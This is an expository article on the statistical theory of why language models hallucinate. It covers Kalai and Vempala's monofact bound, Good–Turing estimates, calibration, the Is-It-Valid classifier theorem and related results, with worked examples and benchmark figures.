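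Much larger errors appeared on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields. Kalai and colleagues report that most models on its leaderboard in June 2025 had a calibration error above 70%, and that all had an accuracy below 30%. They don't give the formula for the error. If it is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, a model with 10% accuracy would need an average stated confidence above 80% to have an error that large. If it is the root-mean-square gap, the average gap could be smaller, but still at least 49 points, because no gap can exceed 100.

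These figures describe models that their developers have since replaced, and they depend heavily on how hard the questions were. A model that gives 95% confidence for every answer has a calibration error of 85% if it gets 10% of the questions right, and 45% if it gets half of them right. Its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones in the second case. A lower calibration error on this exam could therefore reflect more accurate answers, better confidence estimates, or both.

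Calibration error does not measure how often a model states falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answers every question correctly but states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of 100%.

### Stating the cost of an error

Kalai and colleagues also ran an experiment that detects overconfidence without asking the models for a probability. In February 2026 they asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. GPT-4.1 marked each reply as right, wrong or no answer. Some prompts contained only the question, while others also explained the scoring, a format the researchers call an open rubric.

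The prompts with an open rubric offered full credit for a right answer, partial credit t for declining to answer and nothing for a wrong answer. This is equivalent to 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of L = t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Credits of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. With a penalty of 3, a model that is right with probability c scores an average of c − 3(1 − c) points by answering, which is above zero only if c is above 75%. In general, answering scores better on average than declining only if the model's chance of being right is above t.

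The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model generates two independent answers, then checks whether they agree, and abstains if they don't. This is a crude version of confidence over meanings, with two samples instead of 50.

| Model | Right, no scoring stated | Wrong, no scoring stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | Same, with agreement check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
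| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

(The error rates are the differences between each model's accuracy and its score with a penalty of 1 when the prompt didn't state the scoring.)

Without the agreement check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than a program would have scored by answering "I don't know" to every question.

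A negative score is evidence of overconfidence. With a penalty of 3, the score is the share of right answers minus three times the share of wrong ones, so a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right. A model with calibrated confidence that answered only when it was more than 75% sure would have been right more than 75% of the time. With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%. The test requires only counts of right and wrong answers, so it avoids bins and the bias of ECE estimators.

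A positive score on this test would not show that a model is calibrated, since an underconfident model that answers only the easiest questions also scores above zero. Grading mistakes matter more at the highest penalty, where it takes nine right answers to offset one wrong one. The test also measures the model's decision whether to answer, and a model may decide badly because it overestimates its chance of being right or because it estimates that chance well but fails to apply the rule. The models did decline more often as the credit for declining rose, so they followed the rule at least in part.

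The agreement check suggests that the models had usable information about their errors but didn't act on it. When no scoring was stated, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions, while right answers fell only from 49% to 42%. About four in five of the answers it removed were wrong.

How often a model declines also depends on the prompt. When given only the questions, the smaller GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of them and got 20.8% wrong. When told to make its best guess if unsure, it declined 1.5% and got 76.7% wrong. Of the questions it answered, it got 43% right in the first case and 22% in the second, so the questions it declined were mostly ones it would have got wrong.

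## Proof that a calibrated model states falsehoods about facts seen once

A language model can state falsehoods even if its training data contains none. Kalai and Vempala proved this for calibrated models, and their theorem sets a minimum on how often it happens. The minimum depends mainly on how many facts appear only once in the training data.

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. One example is what a named woman ate for lunch last Tuesday. If the training data doesn't mention that lunch, it offers no way to tell the true account from the many false ones. A model can, however, state a systematic fact correctly without having seen it. For example, a model that has learned to compare numbers can state that 572 is less than 120,523 even if no training document does. Below, a candidate is any plausible statement of the arbitrary kind, true or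 false.

### Missing mass and the Good–Turing estimate

Suppose the training data consists of n documents drawn independently from p. The missing mass is the total probability under p of the facts that don't appear in the training data. It is also the chance that the next document drawn from p states one of those facts. If p produces 200 facts with equal probability and the training data contains 150 of them, the missing mass is 0.25.

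The missing mass depends on facts that aren't in the training data, so nobody can calculate it from that data alone. But the monofact rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training documents n, estimates it well. We can see why by removing one document and checking whether its fact appears in any of the others. If it doesn't, the fact would have been new to someone who had read only the rest. Repeating this for every document gives n tests of how often the next document brings a new fact, and the fraction of documents whose fact is new is exactly the monofact rate.

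The averages of the two quantities over many training sets are almost the same:

average missing mass = Σ p(y) × (1 − p(y))ⁿ

average monofact rate = Σ p(y) × (1 − p(y))ⁿ⁻¹

where the sums run over all facts y. They differ by at most 1/n. For a single training set, the gap is at most 3√(ln(4/η)/n) with probability at least 1 − η, whatever p is. With a million documents and η = 0.01, that is 0.007. The statistician I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 in a paper on counting species, and it is now known as the Good–Turing estimate, after him and Alan Turing.

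### Calibration for a model that generates text

Kalai and Vempala define calibration through an operation called coarsening. It sorts the possible outputs into groups and gives every output in a group the group's average probability under p. If B is the group that contains output y, and |B| is the number of outputs in it, the coarsened distribution is

p̄(y) = p(B)/|B|.

A model is calibrated if it equals some coarsening of p, which is p with the outcomes divided into groups and each probability replaced by its group's average. This definition is equivalent to the earlier one, which compared average probabilities within groups. For example, if p gives four outcomes probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, grouping the first two and the last two gives 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, while putting all four in one group gives 0.25 each. Both of these are calibrated, as is p itself.

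Miscalibration is the total variation distance between the model and the coarsened p, with the groups set by the model's own probabilities:

Mis(q,p) = ½ × Σ |q(y) − p̄(y)|.

If all outputs in each group have the same probability under q, this simplifies to half the sum of |q(B) − p(B)| over the groups B.

A real model gives almost every output a different probability, so grouping outputs by exact probability would leave almost every output in its own group, and Mis would simply be the distance between q and p. Kalai and Vempala therefore use adaptive bins. They sort the outputs by their probability under q and cut the list into b bins, each with about 1/b of the model's total probability. With ten bins, the top bin might contain a few thousand common statements and the bottom bin might contain billions of rare ones, but the model would draw about 10% of its outputs from each.

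Mis averages only p within each bin, so wide bins can't hide errors as they can in binned ECE, which averages the predictions as well as the outcomes. With a single bin, Mis is the distance between q and the uniform distribution, so any model that favours some outputs over others counts as miscalibrated.

### The bound and its assumptions

With probability at least 1 − η, whatever training method produced the model,

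hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − Mis(q,p) − 3e^(−s)/η − √(6 ln(6/η)/n).

The number s measures how rare true candidates are, with at least e^s false ones for each true one. The term containing s allows for lucky guesses, and the last term allows for error in the Good–Turing estimate.

Kalai and Vempala assume the following:

- Each document states at most one candidate.
- The training data contains no errors, and the true candidates are exactly those to which p gives some probability.
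- False candidates outnumber true ones by at least e^s to 1.
- Once the training data is known, all unseen candidates are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability under p. This is the regularity assumption.

Regularity only makes sense if there is uncertainty about which candidates are true. Kalai and Vempala therefore treat the world, meaning the set of facts and their probabilities, as a random draw. The probability 1 − η is over both this draw and the choice of training documents. The theorem needs this randomness because in any fixed world, some model happens to state exactly the right facts.

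### A world with a million facts

Suppose there are 10 billion candidates, of which 1,000,000, chosen at random, are true. Each true fact is equally likely to appear in a document. The training data has 1,609,000 documents, so each fact appears 1.609 times on average, and the chance that a given fact never appears is e^(−1.609), or 0.20. The training data covers about 800,000 facts, and the missing mass is 0.20. About 322,000 facts appear exactly once. Dividing that by the number of documents gives a monofact rate of 0.20 as well.

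Here are five models of this world, with outputs grouped by exact probability. (Read literally, the adaptive bins would merge the seen facts with candidates that a model never generates.)

| Model | Probability on unseen candidates | Mis | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats only seen facts, all equally often | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Spreads 0.1 over all unseen candidates | 0.1 | 0.1 | almost 0.1 |
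| Spreads 0.2 over all unseen candidates | 0.2 | 0 | almost 0.2 |
| Gives all 10 billion candidates equal probability | 0.9999 | 0 | 0.9999 |
| Equals p exactly | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The model that only repeats what it has seen gives the seen facts a total probability of 1 and everything else 0, whereas p gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Half the sum of these two gaps is 0.2. The model never states a falsehood, but it also leaves out all 200,000 facts it hasn't seen.

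The model that spreads a probability of 0.2 over the unseen candidates gets both totals right and is perfectly calibrated. But only about 1 in 50,000 of those candidates is true, so nearly every new statement it generates is false. Between these two models, each percentage point less hallucination comes with a percentage point more miscalibration.

A model equal to p is calibrated and never wrong, but to find it, a training method would have to pick the 200,000 missing facts out of nearly 10 billion candidates by luck. The bound holds with probability 1 − η, so it allows for rare exceptions like this one.

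At 99% confidence, η is 0.01. There are 9,999 false candidates for each true one, so the lucky-guess term is 3 × 0.0001/0.01 = 0.03. The estimation term is √(6 × ln 600/1,609,000), or about 0.005. The lower bound for a calibrated model is therefore 0.200 − 0.030 − 0.005 = 0.165. At 90% confidence it rises to about 0.193. At 99.9% the lucky-guess term alone is 0.3, which exceeds 0.200, so the bound falls below zero and provides no guarantee.

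### How the proof works

Since the training data contains no errors, every false candidate is unseen. The hallucination rate is therefore the probability that the model gives to unseen candidates, minus the probability that it gives to unseen candidates that are true. The proof shows that the first probability must be large and the second is almost always small.

1. Mis is a total variation distance, so q and the coarsened p can't differ by more than Mis on any set of outputs. The model must therefore give the unseen candidates at least their probability under the coarsened p, minus Mis.
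2. Coarsening hardly changes the probability of the unseen candidates. It can move probability from unseen candidates to seen facts only where they share a group, and there are far too few seen facts to take much. In the example, the expected loss is at most 800,000 × 0.2/10 billion, or 0.000016.
3. Lucky guesses are rare. An unseen candidate in the example has a 0.00002 chance of being true, so however the model distributes its guesses, it can't expect to put more than 0.00002 of its total probability on unseen truths.
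4. The expected loss and the expected luck are each at most e^(−s), so together they average at most 2e^(−s). Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. Here it turns the average into the term 3e^(−s)/η, which fails with probability at most 2η/3. The Good–Turing estimate uses up the remaining η/3.

The last step subtracts more than it needs to. In the example, it subtracts 0.03 for expected loss and luck, which add up to less than 0.00004. A calibrated model in that world would almost certainly hallucinate at a rate close to 20%, not 16.5%.

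Kalai and Vempala also show that no general lower bound on the hallucination rate could be much higher than the monofact rate. They construct a model that memorises the seen facts, spreads a total probability of 1 minus the monofact rate evenly over them, and spreads the rest evenly over the unseen candidates. This model never hallucinates more often than the monofact rate. With probability at least 1 − η, its miscalibration is at most 3√(ln(4/η)/n), which is 0.006 in the example at 99% confidence. The model would be very poor as a chatbot, but the construction works in any world, without the regularity assumption. Kalai and colleagues give a similar construction, with an error rate of at most about the singleton rate, in a later theory that includes prompts and draws on the difficulty of recognising valid answers.

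So the monofact rate is close to the lowest hallucination rate that a calibrated model can achieve under the assumptions. A calibrated model can hallucinate more often than this, as does the one that treats all 10 billion candidates alike.

### How much rests on regularity and calibration

Regularity is the assumption most likely to fail. Some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model that has learned their habits can guess an unreported lunch correctly. Suppose patterns in the data showed that the 200,000 missing facts were all among 400,000 candidates. A model could spread the 0.2 probability it gives to new statements evenly over those candidates and stay perfectly calibrated. Half its new statements would then be false, for a hallucination rate of 10%, well below the monofact rate.

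The theorem tolerates a limited amount of this. If no unseen candidate is more than r times as likely to be true as the average one, and the same limit holds for expected probabilities, the lucky-guess term is multiplied by r. Even a world without habits can need r above 1. Each person eats only one lunch a day, so a report of that lunch rules out every other account of it. If the training data covers 80% of all lunches, a candidate about one of the remaining lunches is roughly five times as likely to be true as the average unseen candidate. With r = 5, the guaranteed floor in the example would drop from 0.165 to about 0.045 at 99% confidence, though the actual hallucination rate of a calibrated model might hardly change.

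The other assumptions mostly make the model's task easier, since real training data contains errors and real prompts can be misleading. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt beginning "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true completion. But they concede that documents containing several facts each might lower the minimum, in which case their bound would not apply.

A low cross-entropy loss can't replace calibration in the theorem. Kalai and Vempala take any model and build another that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise draws from the original. The new model hallucinates less than 1% of the time, and its loss is higher by at most ln 100, or 4.6, per document. For a 1,000-word document with a loss of 2 per word, that is an increase of about 0.2%. The new model is badly miscalibrated, because hardly any real document consists of the word "yay". A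 model can therefore have a very low loss and almost never hallucinate, so anyone arguing that pretraining leads to hallucination has to explain why pretraining would produce calibration as well as a low loss.

### Facts that the theorem exempts

Like systematic facts, frequently repeated facts are exempt from the theorem, because hardly any of them are missing from the training data. If the training data in the example had 10 million documents instead of 1.6 million, each fact would appear ten times on average. Only about 45 of the million facts would then be absent, so the lower bound would vanish.

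More data doesn't always help this much. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many natural collections, a few items are very common, many are rare, and a constant fraction appears exactly once however large the collection grows. Minutes of public meetings and social media posts contain many facts that nobody repeats. If half of the posts about people's lunches state a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should be wrong in about half of the lunch reports it generates.

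The bound can be applied separately to different kinds of fact, each with its own monofact rate and miscalibration. Invented references are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. In 2023, lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research with invented cases. But real publications seldom appear only once, because even a paper that nobody cites is usually listed on its authors' CVs, their institutions' websites and several indexes. The monofact rate for references should therefore be low, except for very recent ones, and the theorem does not imply that a calibrated model will invent them.

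Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as another possible cause. A model may have more parameters than there are articles in the world, but those parameters also have to store everything else.

### Limited memory as a cause

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, develop this idea into a theorem. They rule out missing facts by assuming a closed world, in which the true facts are exactly those in the training data. Given a candidate fact, the model outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that it is true. The only constraint is memory, measured in bits of information stored per fact.

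One might expect a model with too little memory to forget some facts, or to be less sure of all of them. Guo and Li prove that neither is the best use of memory when the model is scored by cross-entropy loss and true facts are a tiny share of all candidates. The best strategy gives every true fact the same high confidence. It gives most false candidates a confidence of zero, but a fraction h of them get the same high confidence as the true facts. That fraction depends only on the memory used:

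bits per fact = log₂(1/h).

With 10 bits per fact, h is 1/1,024. Among the 10 billion candidates in the earlier example, nearly 10 million false ones would be indistinguishable from the million true ones. Raising the confidence required for acceptance wouldn't help, because any threshold that rejects these falsehoods also rejects every true fact. The same tradeoff occurs in Bloom filters, compact data structures that recognise every stored item but also accept some that were never stored.

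Guo and Li trained very small networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. As predicted, some false strings got the same high confidence as the true ones. The networks' outputs implied about 12% more stored information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. Guo and Li also fine-tuned a language model with 2 billion parameters on 10,000 identifiers, either random numbers or the ISBNs of real books. For these models, the excess over the minimum was 14% to 22%. They stored less than 0.3 bits per parameter, compared with about 2 bits for the small networks, so a large parameter count doesn't guarantee much memory for a particular kind of fact.

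The theorem doesn't assume calibration, and repeating facts in the training data helps only if it leads the model to use more memory for them. This makes limited memory a plausible explanation for invented references, but the evidence is indirect because the ISBN models judged numbers they were given. The fraction h is the share of false candidates a model accepts, and a model could accept many falsehoods when asked about them but seldom generate one.

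### Averages that match no valid answer

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Hallucinations Bad Estimations?* that even unlimited memory would not be enough to prevent hallucinations. They start from the fact that the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average. If a question has two equally common valid answers, 0 and 10, that average is 5, which is not a valid answer. They count an output as a hallucination if it is improbable under every hidden category that the valid answers fall into. They construct infinitely many cases in which the loss-minimising estimate is a hallucination, and under further assumptions they give a lower bound on the probability that this happens.

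The argument fits systems that output one blended estimate, such as an image model that produces something between a cat and a dog. It fits language models poorly, because they draw one answer at a time from a distribution. If half of all writers answer "cat" and half answer "dog", the distribution with the lowest cross-entropy loss gives each word 50%, and every answer drawn from it is valid. Liu and colleagues extend their proof to cross-entropy, but they treat the whole list of probabilities as the output, so the 50–50 list counts as a hallucination because it resembles neither the cat writers' list nor the dog writers' list.

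Their abstract attributes hallucination to "estimation errors induced by miscalibration". Yet the theorems do not define calibration or assume that the model is calibrated or miscalibrated, and the 50–50 prediction is perfectly calibrated.

The language experiment doesn't close the gap. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on 600 question-answer pairs and measured how closely the models' wording resembled common wrong answers in TruthfulQA. The similarity score rose from 0.20 to about 0.25 for the smaller model and from 0.19 to about 0.21 for the larger. Similar wording is a weak sign of error, since a correct answer ("the seeds pass through you") can share many letters with a wrong one ("the seeds grow inside you").

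### Probability on anything unseen

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, separate two claims in Kalai and Vempala's theorem. The first is that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate, and the second is that it must do so at about the rate of the missing mass. For the first, they replace calibration with a weaker condition, that the model innovates, meaning it gives any probability to statements outside its training data.

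A model that hallucinates must innovate, because the training data contains only true statements. Conversely, Das and Srivastava prove that a model that innovates also hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, where K is the largest possible number of true statements and |U| is the number of unseen statements, true or false. This bound is 99.99% in the example with a million facts. The proof assumes only that true statements are rare and, from the regularity assumption, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

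They also prove a result about rates without using calibration. With probability at least 1 − η,

hallucination rate ≥ q(U) × (1 − K/(η|U|)),

where q(U) is the probability that the model gives to unseen statements. At 99% confidence, a model in the example that gives them 20% must hallucinate at least 19.8% of the time. This is tighter than Kalai and Vempala's 16.5%, but it takes the model's behaviour as given and doesn't explain why a model would give 20% to unseen statements in the first place.

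Calibration provides that explanation, and it returns when Das and Srivastava restate their results in terms of the missing mass. One version is

hallucination rate ≥ missing mass/(K + 1) − 1/(η|U|) − Mis(q,p).

Kalai and Vempala's bound under these weaker assumptions has an error term that grows with the number of training documents, and it guarantees nothing in the example. The new bound guarantees very little. For a calibrated model at 99% confidence, it is about 0.2/1,000,001 − 0.00000001, or roughly one falsehood in 5 million statements. So without the stronger regularity assumption, we can still prove that a calibrated model hallucinates, but we can't yet usefully estimate how often.

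Miscalibration alone doesn't prevent falsehoods, since a model that always gives the same wrong birthday is also miscalibrated. Under these assumptions, only a model that never goes beyond its training data is safe from stating falsehoods.

That conclusion depends on unseen statements being arbitrary, since a correct sum that appears in no training document also counts as innovation. Das and Srivastava tested a looser case. They trained simple models, which predict each word from the few before it, on 2,350 short customer reviews. One human judge and four language models then decided whether each generated text could be a review. For every judge, the share of texts rejected closely tracked the share that were new. Models this simple mostly write nonsense when they depart from their training data, so the result may not carry over to modern language models, as Das and Srivastava acknowledge.

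### Validity against breadth

A calibrated model gives some probability to every true statement, including unseen ones, because every group that contains a true statement has an average above zero. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, call this property breadth and study what follows from it alone. In their setting, the set of valid texts is unknown but comes from a known list of possible sets, and the model receives more and more random valid examples. They ask whether the model can eventually produce every unseen valid text and nothing invalid.

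For example, suppose the valid outputs are either all whole numbers, including negative ones, or all whole numbers from some unknown minimum upwards. Any finite set of examples leaves both possibilities open. A model that only generates numbers above the smallest one it has seen is never wrong, but if there is no minimum, it always leaves out infinitely many valid numbers. A model that might generate any whole number has full breadth, but it never stops making errors if there is a minimum.

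Kalavasis and colleagues prove that validity and breadth are incompatible for every list where no method could eventually identify the right set from valid examples. Most interesting lists are of this kind. The proof is by contradiction. If a model's possible outputs eventually matched the valid set, one could identify the set by testing which texts the model can produce, but by assumption no method can identify it. The original proof covered models for which such a test is always possible, including all those that write one token at a time. Other researchers later extended the result to models without this guarantee.

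Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had already shown that, for any countable list of possible sets of valid texts, a model that gives up breadth can eventually generate only new, valid texts. If the model is also trained on invalid examples labelled as such, it can achieve both validity and breadth for every countable list. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for using human feedback in post-training to teach a model what not to say.

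This argument doesn't assume calibration, rare truths or regularity, and the conflict persists however much data the model is given. But it doesn't give an error rate, because a model fails the test of validity whether it states one falsehood in a trillion outputs or one in five. The theorem therefore can't replace Kalai and Vempala's as an estimate of how often a model will be wrong.

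## Proof that generating valid text is harder than recognising it

Kalai and Vempala's bound applies only to arbitrary facts, and it does not allow for prompts or for the answer "I don't know", both of which real chatbots handle. Kalai and colleagues later proved a theorem without these limits. They turn a language model into a classifier that sorts text into valid and invalid, and prove that a calibrated model generates errors at least about twice as often as this classifier makes mistakes. Every known cause of misclassification, a subject researchers have studied for decades, is therefore a possible cause of false statements.

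### A classifier made from a language model

Kalai and colleagues call the sorting task the Is-It-Valid problem. Each case is a prompt with a response, which must be classified as valid or not. Half of the cases come from the training distribution p and are all valid, because p is assumed to be free of errors. The other half has the same mix of prompts, but each response is picked uniformly at random from the plausible wrong ones. If a prompt asks for someone's birthday, for example, the wrong response is one of the 364 other dates. Random guessing would misclassify half of the cases on average.

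A language model can classify responses as valid or erroneous without further training. Let m be the smallest number of wrong responses that any prompt has. The classifier labels a response valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/m, and an error otherwise. If every prompt asks for a birthday, m is 364 and the threshold is 1/364, or about 0.27%. If the model writes statements without a prompt, the threshold is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in the error set E.

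Without prompts, the task presents a valid statement x with probability p(x)/2 and each error with probability 1/(2|E|). The threshold is 1/|E|, the value of p(x) at which these two probabilities are equal. A statement passes if the model would generate it with probability greater than 1/|E|, which is the chance of picking any particular error in a random draw from the errors.

### The theorem

Let v be the largest number of valid responses that any prompt has. For every language model and every error-free training distribution,

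error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − v/m − δ.

The error rate is the generative error rate, and the misclassification rate is the share of Is-It-Valid cases that the model's classifier gets wrong. The last term, δ, is the threshold calibration gap. If T is the set of all prompts and responses above the threshold, then

δ = |q(T) − p(T)|.

So δ is 0 if the model's responses are above the threshold as often as the training responses are.

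The theorem has no failure probability and makes no assumption about how the model learned. It treats the model only as a distribution over responses, so it also covers models that search the web or reason before they answer.

In a December 2025 talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala raised the objection that a model that always says "I don't know" can't tell valid text from invalid, yet never states a falsehood. The lower bound allows for such a model because it is badly miscalibrated. If the training text always answers the question, δ is 1 and the misclassification rate is 1/2, so the bound is 2 × 1/2 − v/m − 1, which is below zero.

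The factor of 2 is needed because valid responses make up only half of the Is-It-Valid cases. If the classifier rejects 20% of the training responses, that counts as a misclassification rate of only 10%. Kalai and colleagues point out that the factor couldn't be much larger, because when valid and invalid responses are indistinguishable, the misclassification rate is close to 1/2 and the error rate can't exceed 1.

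### Above and below the threshold

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, which the proof deals with in turn. It can accept a wrong response, which must be above the threshold, or reject a valid one, which must be at or below it.

Suppose the classifier accepts a wrong response to a prompt that comes up with probability μ. That response is one of at least m wrong ones, so its share of the Is-It-Valid cases is at most μ/(2m). But the model gives it a probability above 1/m, so it generates this prompt and response with probability above μ/m. That is at least twice as much. Adding up all such responses gives

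probability of generating errors above the threshold ≥ 2 × misclassification above the threshold.

This half of the proof does not use calibration. A model that assigns many wrong responses a probability above the threshold must generate wrong responses, whether or not it is calibrated.

Let B be the set of prompt-response pairs at or below the threshold. The misclassified pairs in B are those with valid responses. They make up p(B)/2 of the Is-It-Valid cases, because p assigns zero probability to errors, so twice the misclassification rate from B is p(B). We therefore need to show that the model generates errors from B with probability not much below p(B).

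This is where δ enters. B contains everything outside T, so q and p differ on B by exactly as much as they do on T, and

q(B) ≥ p(B) − δ.

Some of q(B) goes to valid responses, but not much. Each prompt has at most v of them, and each of those in B has a probability of at most 1/m, so together they get at most v/m. The rest must go to errors:

probability of generating errors from B ≥ p(B) − δ − v/m.

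Adding the two halves gives the theorem.

The training text contains some valid responses that the model can't distinguish from errors. A calibrated model has to give responses rated this low as much total probability as the training text does. Since few of them are valid, most of that probability goes to errors. A model can avoid these errors by moving probability from B to T, and δ measures how much it has moved.

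### Three models and a thousand birthdays

Suppose users ask equally often about the birthdays of 1,000 people. In the training distribution, the response is always the right birthday and never "I don't know", but the training data covers only 800 of the people. Each question has 364 wrong responses and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so v/m is 2/364, or 0.0055. The three models below all give the 800 known birthdays correctly and differ only on the other 200.

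Model A spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for each unknown person. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all of them, including the 200 correct ones. Those correct dates have a total probability of 0.2 under p, which makes the misclassification rate 0.1. Only the known birthdays are above the threshold, and they have a total probability of 0.8 under both q and p, so δ is 0. The floor is 0.2 − 0.0055, or about 0.195. Model A's actual error rate is about 0.199, because its guesses for unknown people are wrong 364 times in 365.

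Model B outputs "I don't know" for all 200. That response has probability 1, above the threshold, so q(T) rises to 1 while p(T) stays at 0.8. Model B's classifier still rejects the 200 right dates, but δ is now 0.2, which cancels the lower bound on its error rate.

Model C picks one date at random for each unknown person and always gives that date. Nearly all of these dates are wrong, but the model assigns each one probability 1, so q(T) is again 1 and p(T) is about 0.8.

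| Model | What it does with the 200 unknown birthdays | Misclassification rate | δ | Floor | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Guesses evenly among all dates | 0.1 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.199 |
| B | Says "I don't know" | 0.1 | 0.2 | Below 0 | 0 |
| C | Always gives one random date | About 0.1 | About 0.2 | Below 0 | About 0.2 |

So a model with this gap in its knowledge has to be miscalibrated to get below the floor, but miscalibration doesn't guarantee fewer errors. Models B and C have almost the same δ because δ compares only the totals above the threshold. It doesn't show whether the extra probability went to "I don't know" or to wrong dates.

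As in the world with a million facts, a model can also abstain in only some cases. If it abstains on 100 of the unknown people and guesses evenly for the rest, δ is 0.1 and the error rate is about 0.1.

Putting more "I don't know" into the training text would reduce these errors but not eliminate them. Suppose people who write about the 200 missing birthdays admit half the time that they don't know the date. A calibrated model could then abstain on half of those questions, and its error rate would fall to about 0.1. To remain calibrated, it would still have to guess on the other half, because it abstains only as often as the writers do, and they may have information that the model lacks.

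### When a calibrated model makes no errors

In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check the theorem against three models that never make errors. One always says "I don't know", and the other two are calibrated models that generate text without prompts.

A model that equals p has no errors and a δ of 0, but its classifier may still make mistakes, because p can give some valid statements a probability below 1/|E|. If V is the set of valid statements, at most |V| statements fall below this threshold, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. Twice the misclassification rate can't exceed this amount, which is why the theorem subtracts |V|/|E| in its lower bound.

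The other model picks uniformly from all valid statements, however often each one occurs in the training text. Each valid statement then has a probability of 1/|V|, which is above the threshold if there are fewer valid statements than errors. In that case the classifier is always right. Since q and p both put all their probability on valid statements, δ is 0, although q may be very different from p.

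Calibration therefore causes errors only when the model can't tell some valid responses from invalid ones.

### The floor for arbitrary facts

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive the misclassification rate from the training data. They assume that each prompt has one right answer, drawn uniformly from a set of possible answers and independently of the answers to other prompts. In the training text, each prompt is followed by this answer with a fixed probability, which can differ between prompts, and otherwise by "I don't know".

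A prompt is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. It plays the same role as the monofact rate for text without prompts, and estimates how often an example drawn from the training distribution would contain an answer to a prompt that has no answer in the training data.

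With probability at least 99%, whatever the training method,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, so a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The 20% must be a share of training examples, not of people. If 200 birthdays appear once each and 800 appear ten times each, a fifth of the people are singletons, but they account for only 200 of the 8,200 training examples, so the singleton rate is 2.4%. The error rate is also weighted by how often each person comes up, because people often ask about famous people.

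The theorem also has an upper bound. An efficient algorithm can produce a model with δ = 0 that, again with probability at least 99%, satisfies

error rate ≤ singleton rate − singleton rate/(M + 1) + 13/√N,

where M is the largest number of wrong responses to any prompt. Kalai and colleagues build this model in the same way as Model A. It memorises the answers it has seen. On every other prompt it abstains as often as the training text would, and otherwise guesses evenly. All the guesses for a prompt have the same probability, so they are either all above a threshold or all below it. This makes the model calibrated at every threshold, including the one in δ.

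For birthdays with a singleton rate of 0.2, the two bounds are as follows.

| Training examples | Correction (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound when δ = 0 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.201 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 | 0.200 |

With 10,000 examples the correction is 0.90, and the theorem guarantees nothing for most datasets.

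### Why unseen answers are a coin toss

The proof of the lower bound relies on the training data containing no information about the answers to prompts it leaves unanswered. We can therefore treat those answers as if they were drawn after training. By then the classifier is fixed, and for each unanswered prompt it accepts some share of the possible answers.

Suppose the classifier accepts a tenth of the possible answers. The right answer is drawn afterwards, so the classifier has a 90% chance of rejecting it. On average, it accepts 10% of the wrong answers. Right and wrong answers each make up half of the cases, so the expected misclassification rate is (90% + 10%)/2 = 50%. The result is the same for any share accepted, because accepting more answers raises the expected error on wrong answers by as much as it lowers the expected error on right ones.

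The classifier is therefore wrong half the time on average on unanswered prompts, so they contribute half their total probability to its error rate. Doubling this contribution gives their total probability, which is about the singleton rate, and the general theorem uses it to give a lower bound on the generative model's error rate.

The correction term containing N is needed because the singleton rate is only an estimate and the classifier might be lucky on the unanswered prompts. Luck averages out over many prompts unless one is very common, so Kalai and colleagues first show that a very common prompt is unlikely to stay unanswered in a large dataset.

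Most of the correction comes from simplifying the formula at the end. Without that simplification, the correction is about 0.027 instead of 0.118 for a million examples, and about 0.003 instead of 0.015 for 100 million. The lower bound of 0.077 in the table would then be about 0.167.

This theorem is much more useful for birthdays than Kalai and Vempala's. At 99% confidence, Kalai and Vempala subtract 3/(364 × 0.01), or 0.82, for lucky guesses, which would cancel almost any lower bound. They allow the truth of different statements to be linked, so one lucky guess could make many statements right at once. Kalai and colleagues subtract only 2/364 because they assume that birthdays are independent, so a model can't be lucky about most of them together.

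### Multiple choice, where calibration drops out

The general theorem guarantees nothing for true-or-false questions. These have one wrong answer each, so m is 1 and v/m is at least 1. For questions with exactly one valid response and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a different bound. If every question has at least C possible answers,

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × lowest misclassification rate.

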